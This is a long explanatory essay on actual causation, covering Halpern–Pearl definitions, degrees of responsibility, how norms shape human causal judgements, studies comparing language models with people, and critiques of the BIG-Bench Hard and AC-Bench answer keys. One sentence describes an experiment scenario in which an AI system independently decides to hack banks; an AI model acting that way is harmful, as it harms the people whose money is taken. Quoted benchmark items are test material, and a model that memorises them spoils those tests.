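In a two-candidate race that ends 17–2, no version counts votes for the loser as causes of the winner's victory. If there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the two older versions do count them. Those versions allow us to suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, making it 9–2–8. If one of the runner-up's two supporters then also switches to the third candidate, the winner only ties for first place. The 2015 version does not allow us to suppose that the eight voters switched.

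Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both older ones, so the newest definition is the strictest.

### Degrees of responsibility

A voter in a landslide seems less responsible for the result than a voter in a close race. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference by giving each cause a degree of responsibility of

1 / (1 + k),

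where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the event necessary for the outcome. Events that aren't causes get 0.

Suppose a candidate wins 6–5. Any one of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one voter could change the result alone, so k = 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's responsibility would be 1/501. The responsibilities add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and 11/6 in the 11–0 vote, so they aren't shares of a fixed total.

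Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 definition. Under the 2015 definition, any six of the eleven voters form a cause, so the 1/6 also equals one divided by the number of voters in that cause. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

Blame is a separate measure that takes into account what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have responsibility 0. But if each marksman thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is his expected responsibility before he fires.

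### Louie's bet

A short story may not make clear which variables the causal model should contain. In one AC-Bench story, Louie will win $100 from his friends if he makes either a layup or a three-point shot during a basketball game. He makes a layup at the start, then misses every shot until the final buzzer, when he makes a three-pointer. The question is whether he won the bet because he made the layup, and the listed answer is yes.

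Zhang and colleagues labelled both shots as sufficient, neither as necessary and neither as a Halpern–Pearl cause. The case has the same structure as the two fires if the only equation is W = max(L, T), where L and T are the two shots and W is winning. Neither shot is then a cause by itself, but each is part of one. Zhang and colleagues write that they use "actual cause" to mean part of a cause, so they should have labelled both shots as Halpern–Pearl causes. Their definition of a sufficient cause also requires it to include part of a Halpern–Pearl cause, so the label "sufficient" already presupposes that each shot is one in their sense.

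A richer model gives a third result. Let P be 1 if the layup wins the bet, and let Q be 1 if the three-pointer wins it while it is still open:

P = L

Q = T × (1 − P)

W = max(P, Q)

These are the rock throwers' equations with different names. Q is 0 in the actual case because the layup had already won the bet. If we hold Q at 0 and take away the layup, Louie loses. The layup is now a cause by itself and the three-pointer is not part of any cause, which matches the answer key.

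Both causal models are defensible. If Louie wins as soon as one shot goes in, the three-pointer comes too late, like Billy's rock. If his friends check only at the end whether he made at least one of the two shots, both count equally. A language model that uses the first causal model would get the final answer right but lose marks for calling the layup a Halpern–Pearl cause.

GPT-4o's rewrite of this story makes the problem worse. Sophia bakes a cake for her party and later adds a batch of cookies. Either would be enough for the party to have dessert, and both are ready when the guests arrive. The question is whether the party had dessert because she baked cookies. The answer key lists "no", in line with Zhang and colleagues' rule that the earliest of several sufficient events preempts the others. But the cake didn't stop the cookies from being dessert, so this looks like overdetermination.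 Acting first also doesn't guarantee preemption, since Billy could throw before Suzy from much further away and her rock could still hit first.

### Who chooses the variables?

The most persistent complaint about the definition is that the modeller can get the desired verdict by adding a variable. In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire, and both occur, so each is part of a cause. If the modeller adds a variable for a fire that the match starts without lightning, its actual value is 0 because lightning struck. Holding it at 0 makes the lightning a cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of any cause. Adding a variable for a fire that the lightning starts without the match would make the match the cause instead.

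Halpern calls this a feature. Someone who adds the first variable evidently cares whether the fire was due to lightning, and gets a verdict on that question. This reply is fair when people can see the model and argue about it. It helps less with a test like AC-Bench, where each story comes with one label and no equations, so the reader has to guess which model the annotator had in mind.

What counts as a cause can also depend on which values the model allows a variable to take. In an example from Dyrkolbotn's *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given him nothing, her dose is a but-for cause and Jane's is not part of a cause. But suppose the model allows Julie only one alternative, giving half a dose. Two halves still kill Bob, so only changing both women's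 doses saves him, and Jane's dose becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's causal status should depend on options Julie never took, and would count Jane as a contributor unless there is independent evidence that Julie preempted her.

Halpern had discussed a similar case, in which one company dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause. Halpern isn't sure that this is right, and suggests that the second company could still bear some blame if it did not know how much the first would dump. That may be sensible for the second company, but it doesn't answer Dyrkolbotn's question about Julie's options.

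All three versions give counterintuitive answers in some cases. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. To fix this, Halpern first proposed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that we rank situations by how normal they are and ignore the abnormal ones, such as one where the assassin adds poison with no antidote there to prompt it.

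Using normality to fix the bodyguard case could cause a problem in the rock-throwing case. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of a situation in which she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate rock somehow fails to hit an intact bottle. Chockler and Halpern thought that this situation might be unreasonable to consider. Under the 2001 definition, excluding it only lowers Suzy's responsibility from 1 to 1/2, because we can suppose instead that Billy never threw. The 2015 definition doesn't allow that, so without that situation Suzy's throw would be merely part of a cause, along with Billy's. Anyone who uses normality this way therefore has to explain why Billy's inexplicable miss is normal enough to consider.

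### Rival accounts

Lawyers have an alternative, the NESS test, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Two simultaneous fires both pass the test, because each forms a sufficient set without the other. Halpern's 2008 paper gives a formal version of the test that agrees with the 2005 definition on all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

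Most of this literature aims for definitions that match intuitions about examples. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, so he argues only that his is useful. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that these intuitions are often subjective and starts from the purpose of statements about actual causes. On this account, such statements help people learn and communicate which things depend on which when nobody is certain that the causal model is correct.

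Beckers therefore simplifies the model by deleting links between variables. A deletion must not remove any dependence that holds in the actual case. An event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in at least one of these simplified models. For the rock throwers, we can delete the link from BH to BS, which is the only way Billy's throw can affect the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and otherwise may or may not shatter. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might not have shattered, so her throw is a cause.

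The "may or may not" requires equations that allow more than one result, which Beckers developed in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024). The account explains why anyone would want to ignore a backup, which Halpern and Pearl's definition mostly doesn't. But it still depends on the chosen variables. Without SH and BH, Suzy's and Billy's throws would have identical roles.

Other researchers doubt that structural equations are the right starting point. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) argues that they are not expressive enough and instead uses a logic of actions and their effects. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) extends that approach to quantities that change continuously. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) keeps Halpern's idea of holding actual facts fixed but states it more abstractly. According to *Counterfactual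 Spaces* (2026), Halpern and Pearl's account remains the most influential, although some philosophers now argue that there are several legitimate notions of actual cause.

In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) raise the more practical objections that existing definitions mostly give all-or-nothing verdicts, were designed for deterministic models, and take too long to compute in large models. With n other variables, there are 2ⁿ possible choices of W. This hardly matters for AC-Bench, whose stories average 2.39 candidate causes, but it does for a model with hundreds of variables.

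They illustrate their alternative with a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender would not get her the loan, because the bank would then check her score and reject her. Changing only her score would not help either, because the bank never looks at it. The but-for test therefore finds no cause. But Alice did not actually fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the cause.

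Halpern's definition requires at least one choice of W that reveals such a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues instead score each candidate by a weighted average over the choices of W, which they can estimate by sampling. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The weights can also reflect how far-fetched a causal route was. For example, dropping a lit match beside a fuel pump can score higher than dropping it far away, where it sets fire to the tail of a squirrel that then runs to the petrol station. But the analyst has to supply the weights and a full probabilistic model, and sampling can miss a cause that only a rare choice of W would reveal.

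## How norms and intentions change causal judgements in people and models

A machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch its battery at the same time, but not if only one does. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both wires touch the battery and the machine short-circuits.

Let R be 1 if the red wire touches the battery, B be 1 if the black wire does, and S be 1 if there is a short circuit. The two wires play the same role in the only equation, S = min(R, B), just as Janet and Kate did in the factory equations. Each wire's contact with the battery is a but-for cause of the short circuit, and so also a Halpern–Pearl cause.

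People pick the red wire as the cause of the short circuit. Hitchcock and Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), included this story in a study with 3,422 participants, each of whom rated a statement about one of the wires from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The statement that the red wire caused the short circuit by touching the battery averaged 4.9, and the same statement about the black wire averaged 2.7. The 327 participants who taught philosophy or had a doctorate in it gave higher ratings, 5.3 and 3.5, but also favoured the red wire.

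The difference is that the red wire violates a norm. Norms can be statistical, describing what usually happens, or prescriptive, describing what ought to happen. Hitchcock and Knobe also count norms of proper functioning, such as how a machine is designed to work, as prescriptive. An event is normal to the extent that it fits both kinds of norm, and abnormal if it violates either.

*Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which someone breaks a rule. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them despite the receptionist's emails. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to take an important message but has no pens left. People agreed that Professor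 Smith caused the problem (5.2 out of 7) and disagreed that the assistant did (2.8).

Professors often take pens, so Smith breaks a rule without doing anything unusual. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two later variations that separate the two kinds of norm. When the rules let professors take pens as well, people were less inclined to say that Smith caused the problem. People still tended to pick the professor when professors always took pens and the assistants, who were allowed to, never did. So a rule affects people's causal judgements even when breaking it is the usual behaviour.

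The story of Janet and Kate also resembles an older one, in which Lauren is supposed to oil a factory's machines and Jane is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Hitchcock and Knobe report that people rated the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown at 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the same claim about Jane at 0.37, with 35 people reading each version. Jane's low rating fits poorly with the "yes" that Zhang and colleagues list for Kate. The cases do differ, since Kate noticed that the machine had no oil, and the question about her names her omission, while the one about Jane names only Jane. Still, a "yes" for Kate looks closer to the result of the but-for test than to people's judgement of Jane.

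### Which alternatives come to mind

Hitchcock and Knobe explain the pattern by how people imagine things could have gone differently. People readily imagine something more normal in place of an abnormal event, but seldom the reverse. In the wire example, they easily think "if only the red one had stayed where it belonged", but wouldn't readily think the same of the black one.

Evidence for this comes from a study that did not ask about causes. Kahneman and Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones, who died on his way home when a truck driver ran a red light. If Jones had left work early, participants mostly completed "if only..." by having him leave at the regular time. If he had taken an unusual scenic route, they mostly wished he had taken his normal one. In both versions, changing either his departure time or his route would have saved him.

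Many philosophers regard this selectivity as a distraction. Mill thought that the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called singling one out "invidious discrimination". Hitchcock and Knobe agree that a causal model should treat the conditions equally, but they argue that selectivity makes judgements of actual causation useful, because it directs attention to the best thing to change. Moving the black wire would also have prevented the short circuit, but the rest of the machine may depend on its position.

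This argument is about what the habit is good for. It doesn't show that people have the habit for that reason, and Hitchcock and Knobe don't claim that it does.

### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Suppose someone is judging whether event A caused the outcome. They imagine the situation many times over, sometimes with A and sometimes without it, and the more normal A is, the more often they imagine it happening. Let p_A be the share of times they do. Each imagined situation leads to one of two checks:

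- If A is absent, they check whether A was necessary, keeping the other event as it actually was.
- If A is present, they check whether A is sufficient, imagining the other event afresh.

The causal strength of A is the proportion of checks that come out in its favour:

strength of A = (1 − p_A) × necessity + p_A × sufficiency

When the outcome needs both A and B, removing A always prevents it, so necessity is 1. Adding A produces the outcome only if B is there too, so sufficiency is p_B. This gives

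strength of A = (1 − p_A) + p_A·p_B.

Suppose p is 0.1 for the red wire and 0.9 for the black one. The red wire then has a strength of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the black wire has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In other words, people mostly imagine the red wire away from the battery, which prevents the short circuit. They mostly imagine the black wire on the battery, which rarely causes one because the red wire is usually elsewhere.

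The formula also makes A's strength depend on how normal B is. In one experiment that Icard and colleagues cite, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than 2 in one version, or more than 11 in another. In both versions, he gets heads and rolls a 12. The coin is equally normal in both, with p = 0.5, but the chance that the dice succeed falls from 35/36 in the first to 1/36 in the second. The formula therefore gives the coin a strength of 0.99 in the first and 0.51 in the second. As it predicts, participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the roll he needed was unlikely.

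### When either event is enough

Now change the machine so that one wire is enough for a short circuit, and let both touch the battery as before. Removing A no longer prevents the outcome, because B actually happened, so necessity is 0. Adding A always produces it, so sufficiency is 1. The formula becomes

strength of A = (1 − p_A) × 0 + p_A × 1 = p_A.

The red wire's strength is now 0.1 and the black wire's is 0.9, so people should judge the abnormal event to be less of a cause than the normal one. This prediction is a good test of the formula because Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had considered the possibility.

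They ran two experiments, each with four stories about two events. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector. In some versions the detector goes off only if two people are there, and in others it goes off if anyone is. Suzy is always supposed to be in the room, but whether Billy is supposed to be there varies. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely events. The table shows the average ratings for the event whose normality varied.

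| Kind of norm | What the outcome needs | Event violates the norm | Event fits the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Both events | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | Either event | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Both events | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Either event | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal appears for both kinds of norm, though it is smaller than the effect it reverses. The first experiment's results come from 426 people, and the second's come from 370, after excluding 110 who failed questions that checked whether they had understood the story.

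The formula correctly predicts the direction of these differences, but not their size. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the original ratings for the wires are 0.65 for red and 0.28 for black. No choice of p_A and p_B can produce both ratings, because they add up to 0.93, and the formula's two strengths always add up to at least 1 when the outcome needs both events. People may also make such judgements without sampling anything. Icard and colleagues did not directly test whether people sample, and note that the formula could be right even if they don't.

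Icard and colleagues' account covers only simple cases so far. In cases of preemption, such as Suzy's and Billy's rocks, one still has to decide which facts to hold fixed when checking necessity, and they leave that open. Later work has extended the general idea to double prevention, in which one person stops another from preventing something. For example, Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter stops Jack. The spill depends on both Mike and Peter, but most people see Mike as more of a cause. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* reports that norms affect judgements here too.

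### Is "cause" another word for blame?

Another explanation is that people are assigning blame when asked about causation. They may confuse the two questions. They may think it misleading to say that the assistant caused the problem when the listener wants to know whose fault it was. Or they may dislike what Professor Smith did and favour whatever conclusion makes him look guilty.

Hitchcock and Knobe reply with cases where a norm is broken and nobody is to blame for the outcome. The wires are one. In another, a hospital patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The pharmacist signs after checking the stock. The doctor signs despite a hospital policy against using the drug for this condition, and the patient recovers with no side effects. Nobody can be to blame for a recovery, but people gave 3.9 to the statement that the doctor's decision caused it and 2.5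 to the one about the pharmacist's. (The paper prints the same averages for philosophers here as for the wires, 5.3 and 3.5. This is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside them is far too small for such a large gap.)

The reversal is better evidence that people don't call Billy a cause because he deserves blame. If they did, breaking the rule should raise his rating however many people it takes to set off the detector, but it lowers his rating when one person is enough. The detector would also have gone off without Billy when he followed the rules, yet his rating was higher then, so the lower rating doesn't seem to be explained by his deserving little blame for something that would have happened anyway.

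Blame may still play some part. One of the four stories in the experiment on broken rules had a good outcome. In the version of that story where the outcome needed both people, breaking the rule raised the rule-breaker's causal rating less than it did in the other stories. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit good outcomes to someone who behaved badly.

A subtler rival is the responsibility view, on which saying that something caused an outcome ordinarily means something close to saying that it was responsible for it. *Following the FAD* draws on this view after presenting evidence that three formal theories, Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition and two that add normality, fail to match ordinary judgements about variations on a simple scenario. The wire example is a weaker objection to this view than to the cruder ones, because an electrician might well say that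 the red wire was responsible for the short circuit, or even to blame for it, without thinking that the wire was guilty.

People's ratings of causation and blame also tend to correlate. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a person tells an AI system to make money or the AI system tells the person to, and the one given the instruction independently decides to hack banks. Participants rated the hacker as more of a cause, more blameworthy and better able to foresee the outcome. This result is consistent with causal judgements influencing blame or with blame influencing causal judgements, and some people may read "caused" as "was responsible for".

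### Intention, knowledge, omission and order

Intentions also shift these judgements, for example when the same push could be an accident or an attack. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, treat responsibility as depending on both the causal role of someone's action and what the action reveals about their intentions.

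Similarly, people judge someone who knowingly brings about a foreseeable harm more harshly than someone who had no idea. The effect of knowledge can be hard to separate from the effect of norms, since people who break a rule often know that they are breaking it. *Statistical norm effects in casual cognition* calls agents' knowledge an often neglected factor and controls for it when testing Icard and colleagues' formula.

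People also tend to pick actions over omissions as the cause of an outcome. They generally pick later events over earlier ones, but may pick an earlier event if it determined what followed.

These factors can conflict within one story. Kate knew the machine had no oil, which makes her look more like a cause. But she only failed to act, and it wasn't her job, both of which make her look less like one. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how someone weighed these factors.

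### What MoCa found in language models

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how people and language models weigh factors such as norms and intentions when they judge causes. They collected 144 causal stories from 20 papers, most of them written to test one or two factors. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break.

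Nie and colleagues collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story, and two experts annotated six factors:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Causal structure | The outcome needs all the events, or any one is enough |
| Agent awareness | The person knows that they are breaking a norm, or doesn't |
| Norm type | Prescriptive or statistical |
| Event normality | Normal or abnormal |
| Action or omission | The person acts or fails to act |
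| Time | The event comes early, late or at the same time as another |

Even the best models matched people's judgements poorly overall. People clearly favoured yes for 48 stories and no for 50, and were split on the other 46, which Nie and colleagues counted as "ambiguous". GPT-4 matched people's category for 43.1% of stories and GPT-3.5-turbo for 35.4%. Answering no every time would have matched 34.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to chat models because they gave one answer per story and could match an ambiguous story only by saying they were not sure. A chat model that always answered yes or no could not have scored above 68%.

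Nie and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor by taking the average rate of yes answers across all stories with one value of the factor and subtracting the average across stories with the other value. For example, if people said yes 60% of the time when the event was abnormal and 35% when it was normal, the effect of abnormality would be 25 percentage points, which is about what the researchers found for people. For language models, they replaced the rate of yes answers with the probability the model gave to yes or, for chat models, its single answer.

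OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, favoured abnormal events as causes more strongly than people did. The smaller models, such as text-curie-001 and Alpaca-7B, showed no such tendency. Nie and colleagues suggest that these models may have been unable to find the norm in the story and work out which event violated it.

The models split differently on norm type. People said yes more often when the story involved a prescriptive norm, as did GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-v1 and some of the small models. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT said yes much more often when the norm was statistical. So neither a model's size nor its general type of training predicts how closely its weighing of norms resembles people's, since Claude-v1 and ChatGPT differed even though both had learned from human feedback.

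Nie and colleagues checked whether models' answers might differ from people's because the models misread the stories. They asked four models to explain some of their mismatched answers. Out of ten causal stories per model, text-curie-001 got the facts wrong in eight, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5-turbo in two each, and GPT-4 in none. They conclude that the larger models really do have different tendencies from people. That is plausible, but the check relies on explanations that the models gave afterwards, which may not be faithful.

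Models could also recognise the factors when asked. Given a few examples and the relevant passage of a story, text-davinci-002 labelled 85.5% of passages correctly. For event normality it scored 80.0%, compared with 50.6% for always choosing the more common label. Kıcıman and colleagues had also tested normality judgements as a separate task. A model may therefore be able to tell that Billy broke a rule but still not weigh this as people do.

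Averaging over all the stories can hide a reversal like the one Icard and colleagues found. Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating by 2.24 points when the outcome needed both people, and lowered it by 0.93 when either was enough. In an equal mix of the two, the average effect would be a rise of about 0.66. A model whose ratings rose by 0.66 in every story would match the human average even though it had missed the reversal. MoCa's annotations include causal structure, but its main comparison treats each factor separately.

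Nie and colleagues also did not assign the factors at random. The stories come from experiments with different aims, so abnormal events might tend to occur alongside actions, for example, or alongside people who knew what they were doing. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their estimates. Comparisons between people and models are more reliable than the estimated effects, because both answered questions about the same stories.

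### Credit and blame for lifting a box

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, ran a more controlled experiment with almost no story. Two contestants on a fictional game show try to lift a box together. Each has a strength from 1 to 10 and makes an effort from 0% to 100%. Each contestant's force is strength times effort, and the pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

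The researchers gave 55 such situations to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4. In the first experiment, the models rated from 0 to 10 how much blame or credit each contestant deserved. In the second, they decided how large a bonus each should get. The human ratings came from two earlier studies with the same task.

Xiang and colleagues compared the answers with seven cognitive models, which are formulas for predicting such ratings. Three use what a contestant actually contributed, measured as force, strength or effort. Another three are counterfactual. One estimates how likely the result would have been to change if the contestant had made a different effort, one does the same for their partner's effort, and one averages the two. The seventh model, called the ensemble, averages the effort model with this averaged counterfactual model.

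An example shows how the formulas differ. Contestants A and B both have strength 5, and the box weighs 5. A makes 20% effort and B makes 60%, so their forces are 1 and 3 and they fail to lift it. The force and effort models both assign more blame to A because A contributed less. The counterfactual model of a single contestant takes every higher effort that contestant could have made, in steps of one percentage point, and calculates the share that would have lifted the box. A needed at least 40%, as do 61 of the 80 higher values, so A gets 0.76. B needed at least 80%, which includes 21 of the 40 higher values, so B gets 0.53.

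All the formulas give the same answer, A, in that example, so it can't distinguish between them. Cases where the contestants match on either force or effort are more informative. When two contestants exerted the same force, the language models gave them about the same credit or blame, while people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder. When two contestants made the same effort, people treated them alike, while the language models mostly favoured the stronger one.

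The table shows how well the best-fitting cognitive model correlated with each set of ratings, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Whose ratings | Best-fitting model, responsibility | Failure | Success | Best-fitting model, bonus | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Force | 0.35 | 0.80 | Force | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | Force | 0.70 | 0.58 | Force | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | Force | 0.71 | 0.82 | Force | 0.81 | 0.95 |
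| People | Ensemble | 0.92 | 0.90 | Effort | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Comparing only the ratings would have hidden much of the difference between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4's ratings of credit for successes correlated with people's at 0.90, although force best explained GPT-4's ratings and people's ratings depended on effort. For blame, the correlation was only 0.46, and GPT-4o-mini's was slightly negative.

The paper's title fits the first experiment better than the second. In the first, people's judgements of responsibility depended partly on what the contestants could have done. In the second, effort alone best explained the bonuses people gave. Effort, like force, is an actual contribution, so people and language models differed over which actual contribution to reward.

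Xiang and colleagues offer several explanations. People may value effort because it shows that someone is willing to cooperate, and models may not have learned this from text. Models may also be worse at counterfactual reasoning, or may not treat it as relevant here. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. The researchers also asked the models for a number straight away, so the results provide no evidence about what the models would have answered after a chain of thought.

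Blame and credit are also different from causation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates them because a person can help cause something without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without being blameworthy. A model that credits the contestant who lifted more might be giving a sensible answer about who caused the box to rise, even though it disagrees with people about who deserves credit.

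### Newer models

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models from three companies in a follow-up, *Actual or counterfactual?*, and again found that the models relied mainly on force. The models differed from people when the contestants failed rather than when they succeeded, as the weak correlations for blame in the first study suggest.

MoCa's figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and related research from 2026 does not repeat its comparison. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on problems where two causes share an effect, as the wires and the battery do, and found that the models reasoned in a more rule-like way than people. But those problems test inferences about causes and effects, and do not involve breaking a norm.

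*Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) puts norms directly into its prompts for the causal questions in BIG-Bench Hard. One prompt has the model consider, before answering, whether the event was normal and permitted or abnormal and prohibited. Another tells it that a typical person does not call every necessary factor a cause. If the model then picks the abnormal or prohibited event as the cause, it has been given a hint about how people judge, so its answer can't show whether it would have given the norm any weight without one.

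## Yes-or-no test questions, their answer keys and models' scores

Many published scores for language models on actual causation come from one collection of psychologists' stories, or from stories derived from it. BIG-Bench's causal judgement task has 190 of these stories, from 30 psychology papers published between 1989 and 2021. Each story ends with a yes-or-no question, and the answer key uses the answer that the majority of human participants gave.

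### How the stories became a hard test

BIG-Bench Hard includes 187 of the questions. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), its creators started with more than 200 tasks. They discarded those with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no scores from human raters, and those that couldn't be marked by multiple choice or exact match. They also discarded every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. Causal judgement was one of the 23 tasks left.

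*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) repeats the official description of the task, which is to determine how a typical person would answer a causal question about a story. The questions include the same instruction. In a copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, the wire story comes with the question of whether the black wire caused the short circuit, and the listed answer is no. A model that relied on the but-for test would answer yes and be marked wrong. That is fair given the instruction, because Hitchcock and Knobe's participants mostly rejected the claim that the black wire was a cause.

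Another item on Hugging Face is a version of the oil story in which Kate doesn't notice that Janet forgot the machine. The question is whether Janet's omission caused the breakdown, and the listed answer is yes. Psychologists write such near-copies to see how a small change, like whether Kate noticed, affects people's answers. Because the language model test includes near-copies, its 187 questions cover fewer than 187 separate situations.

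Only 141 of the 187 questions ask about causation, and the other 46 ask about intention. In one of the intention questions, Frank T. decides to shoot his neighbour, but he has no experience with guns, his hand slips and the shot goes wild. The bullet ricochets into the neighbour, and the question is whether Frank T. shot him intentionally. Someone could answer that correctly without a view on what makes one event cause another.

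### What a majority answer means

The answer key gives the majority's answer to each question, however small the majority. In one of the stories that Nie and colleagues collected, Lauren and Jane share a computer that usually crashes if both log on at once. Jane breaks company policy by logging on in the morning, when only Lauren is allowed to, and the computer crashes. Of 25 people asked whether Jane caused the crash, 92% said yes. The answer key would be the same if 13 had said yes and 12 had said no.

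People split 60–40 or closer on nearly a third of Nie and colleagues' causal stories. If the BIG-Bench Hard questions are similar, about 60 of the 187 answers rest on votes that close.

When the majority is narrow, the answer can easily come out the other way with different participants. Suppose that 55% of all people would say yes to some question. A study that asks 25 of them will get a majority for no about 31% of the time. If 70% would say yes, this happens about 2% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, since the original studies had different numbers of participants. But a model's disagreement with the key on a 55–45 question should hardly count as a mistake.

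Because the answer key records what most people said, the average human rater's score of 69.6% on the BIG-Bench Hard questions measures how often a rater agrees with the majority, not how often people judge causation correctly. Suppose the majorities on three stories were 51%, 70% and 88%. Someone picked at random from the same population would match the key 69.7% of the time on average, because people disagree with each other. A program that gave the majority answer to every question would score 100%.

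So a model that scores above 69.6% has predicted the crowd better than one member of the crowd usually does. It has not shown a better grasp of causation than people have. (The human raters may also have tried to guess what a typical person would say instead of giving their own view, in which case the 69.6% mixes disagreement with bad guesses.)

### From 187 questions to 1,093

Zhang and colleagues wanted AC-Bench to cover only actual causation, and kept 133 questions. Removing the 46 questions about intention would have left 141, so they must also have removed eight about causation. They then added 30 questions about other events in the same stories and had to supply the answers to these themselves.

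GPT-4o produced the remaining 930 questions, 85% of the test, by rewriting these 163 seeds in two stages. In the first, it was prompted to move the story to a different real-world setting, preserve the reasoning and the factor values, and provide questions and answers. In the second, it added details, removed others and rearranged the story to make it less like the original.

The test has 588 questions whose answer is yes (53.8%) and 505 whose answer is no. The stories average about 163 words and 8.5 sentences each.

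The rewrites are the weakest part of AC-Bench because nobody repeated the psychologists' experiments on the new stories. Each new answer is correct only if people would judge the new story as they judged the old one. Whether they would depends on small details of wording, which the second stage changes.

The rewrite of the wire story has this problem. A greenhouse has a storage tank fed by two valves. Valve A manages the daily flow of water, and valve B is an emergency bypass that should stay shut. One open valve does no harm. One morning, someone doing a routine inspection mistakenly leaves both open for hours, and the tank floods the greenhouse. The question is whether valve A caused the overflow. The answer in the key is still no, and valve A is still annotated as violating no norm. In the original story the black wire was where it belonged, but the new story describes leaving valve A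 open as a mistake too. A yes answer may therefore reflect a more careful reading of the story than GPT-4o's.

Zhang and colleagues present this pair as an example of how rewriting makes questions harder. The original states that the machine will short-circuit if both wires touch the battery, while the rewrite leaves the reader to infer the equivalent. Rewriting can also add distractions, such as the main course and appetisers that Sophia prepares between her cake and her cookies. Both changes could make a question harder in a useful way, but models could also score lower because the listed answer no longer fits the story, and the scores alone don't show which is the reason.

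The annotations have a similar weakness, because only one student annotated the factors, with help from GPT-4. Agreement between annotators therefore can't be measured. GPT-4's help could also have biased the labels towards its own judgements, which would matter because GPT-4 is one of the models tested. There is no obvious sign of this, since GPT-4 does not agree with the annotations more often than the third-best of the seven models on any of the five factors.

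Zhang and colleagues checked the new questions with the algorithm from AC-Reason, their own method, which computes a verdict from the factor labels. This check can find some errors, such as an answer that contradicts its labels. It can't find the problem with valve A, because the labels and the answer were copied together, and the algorithm will compute the copied answer from the copied labels whether or not those labels still fit the story.

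The check also favours one theory. People's answers sometimes differ from what any formal account implies, so such a question could fail the check even though its answer is right. If these questions are corrected or dropped, the remaining questions will be ones where the algorithm's answers match the key. That would make AC-Bench easier for AC-Reason than for other methods.

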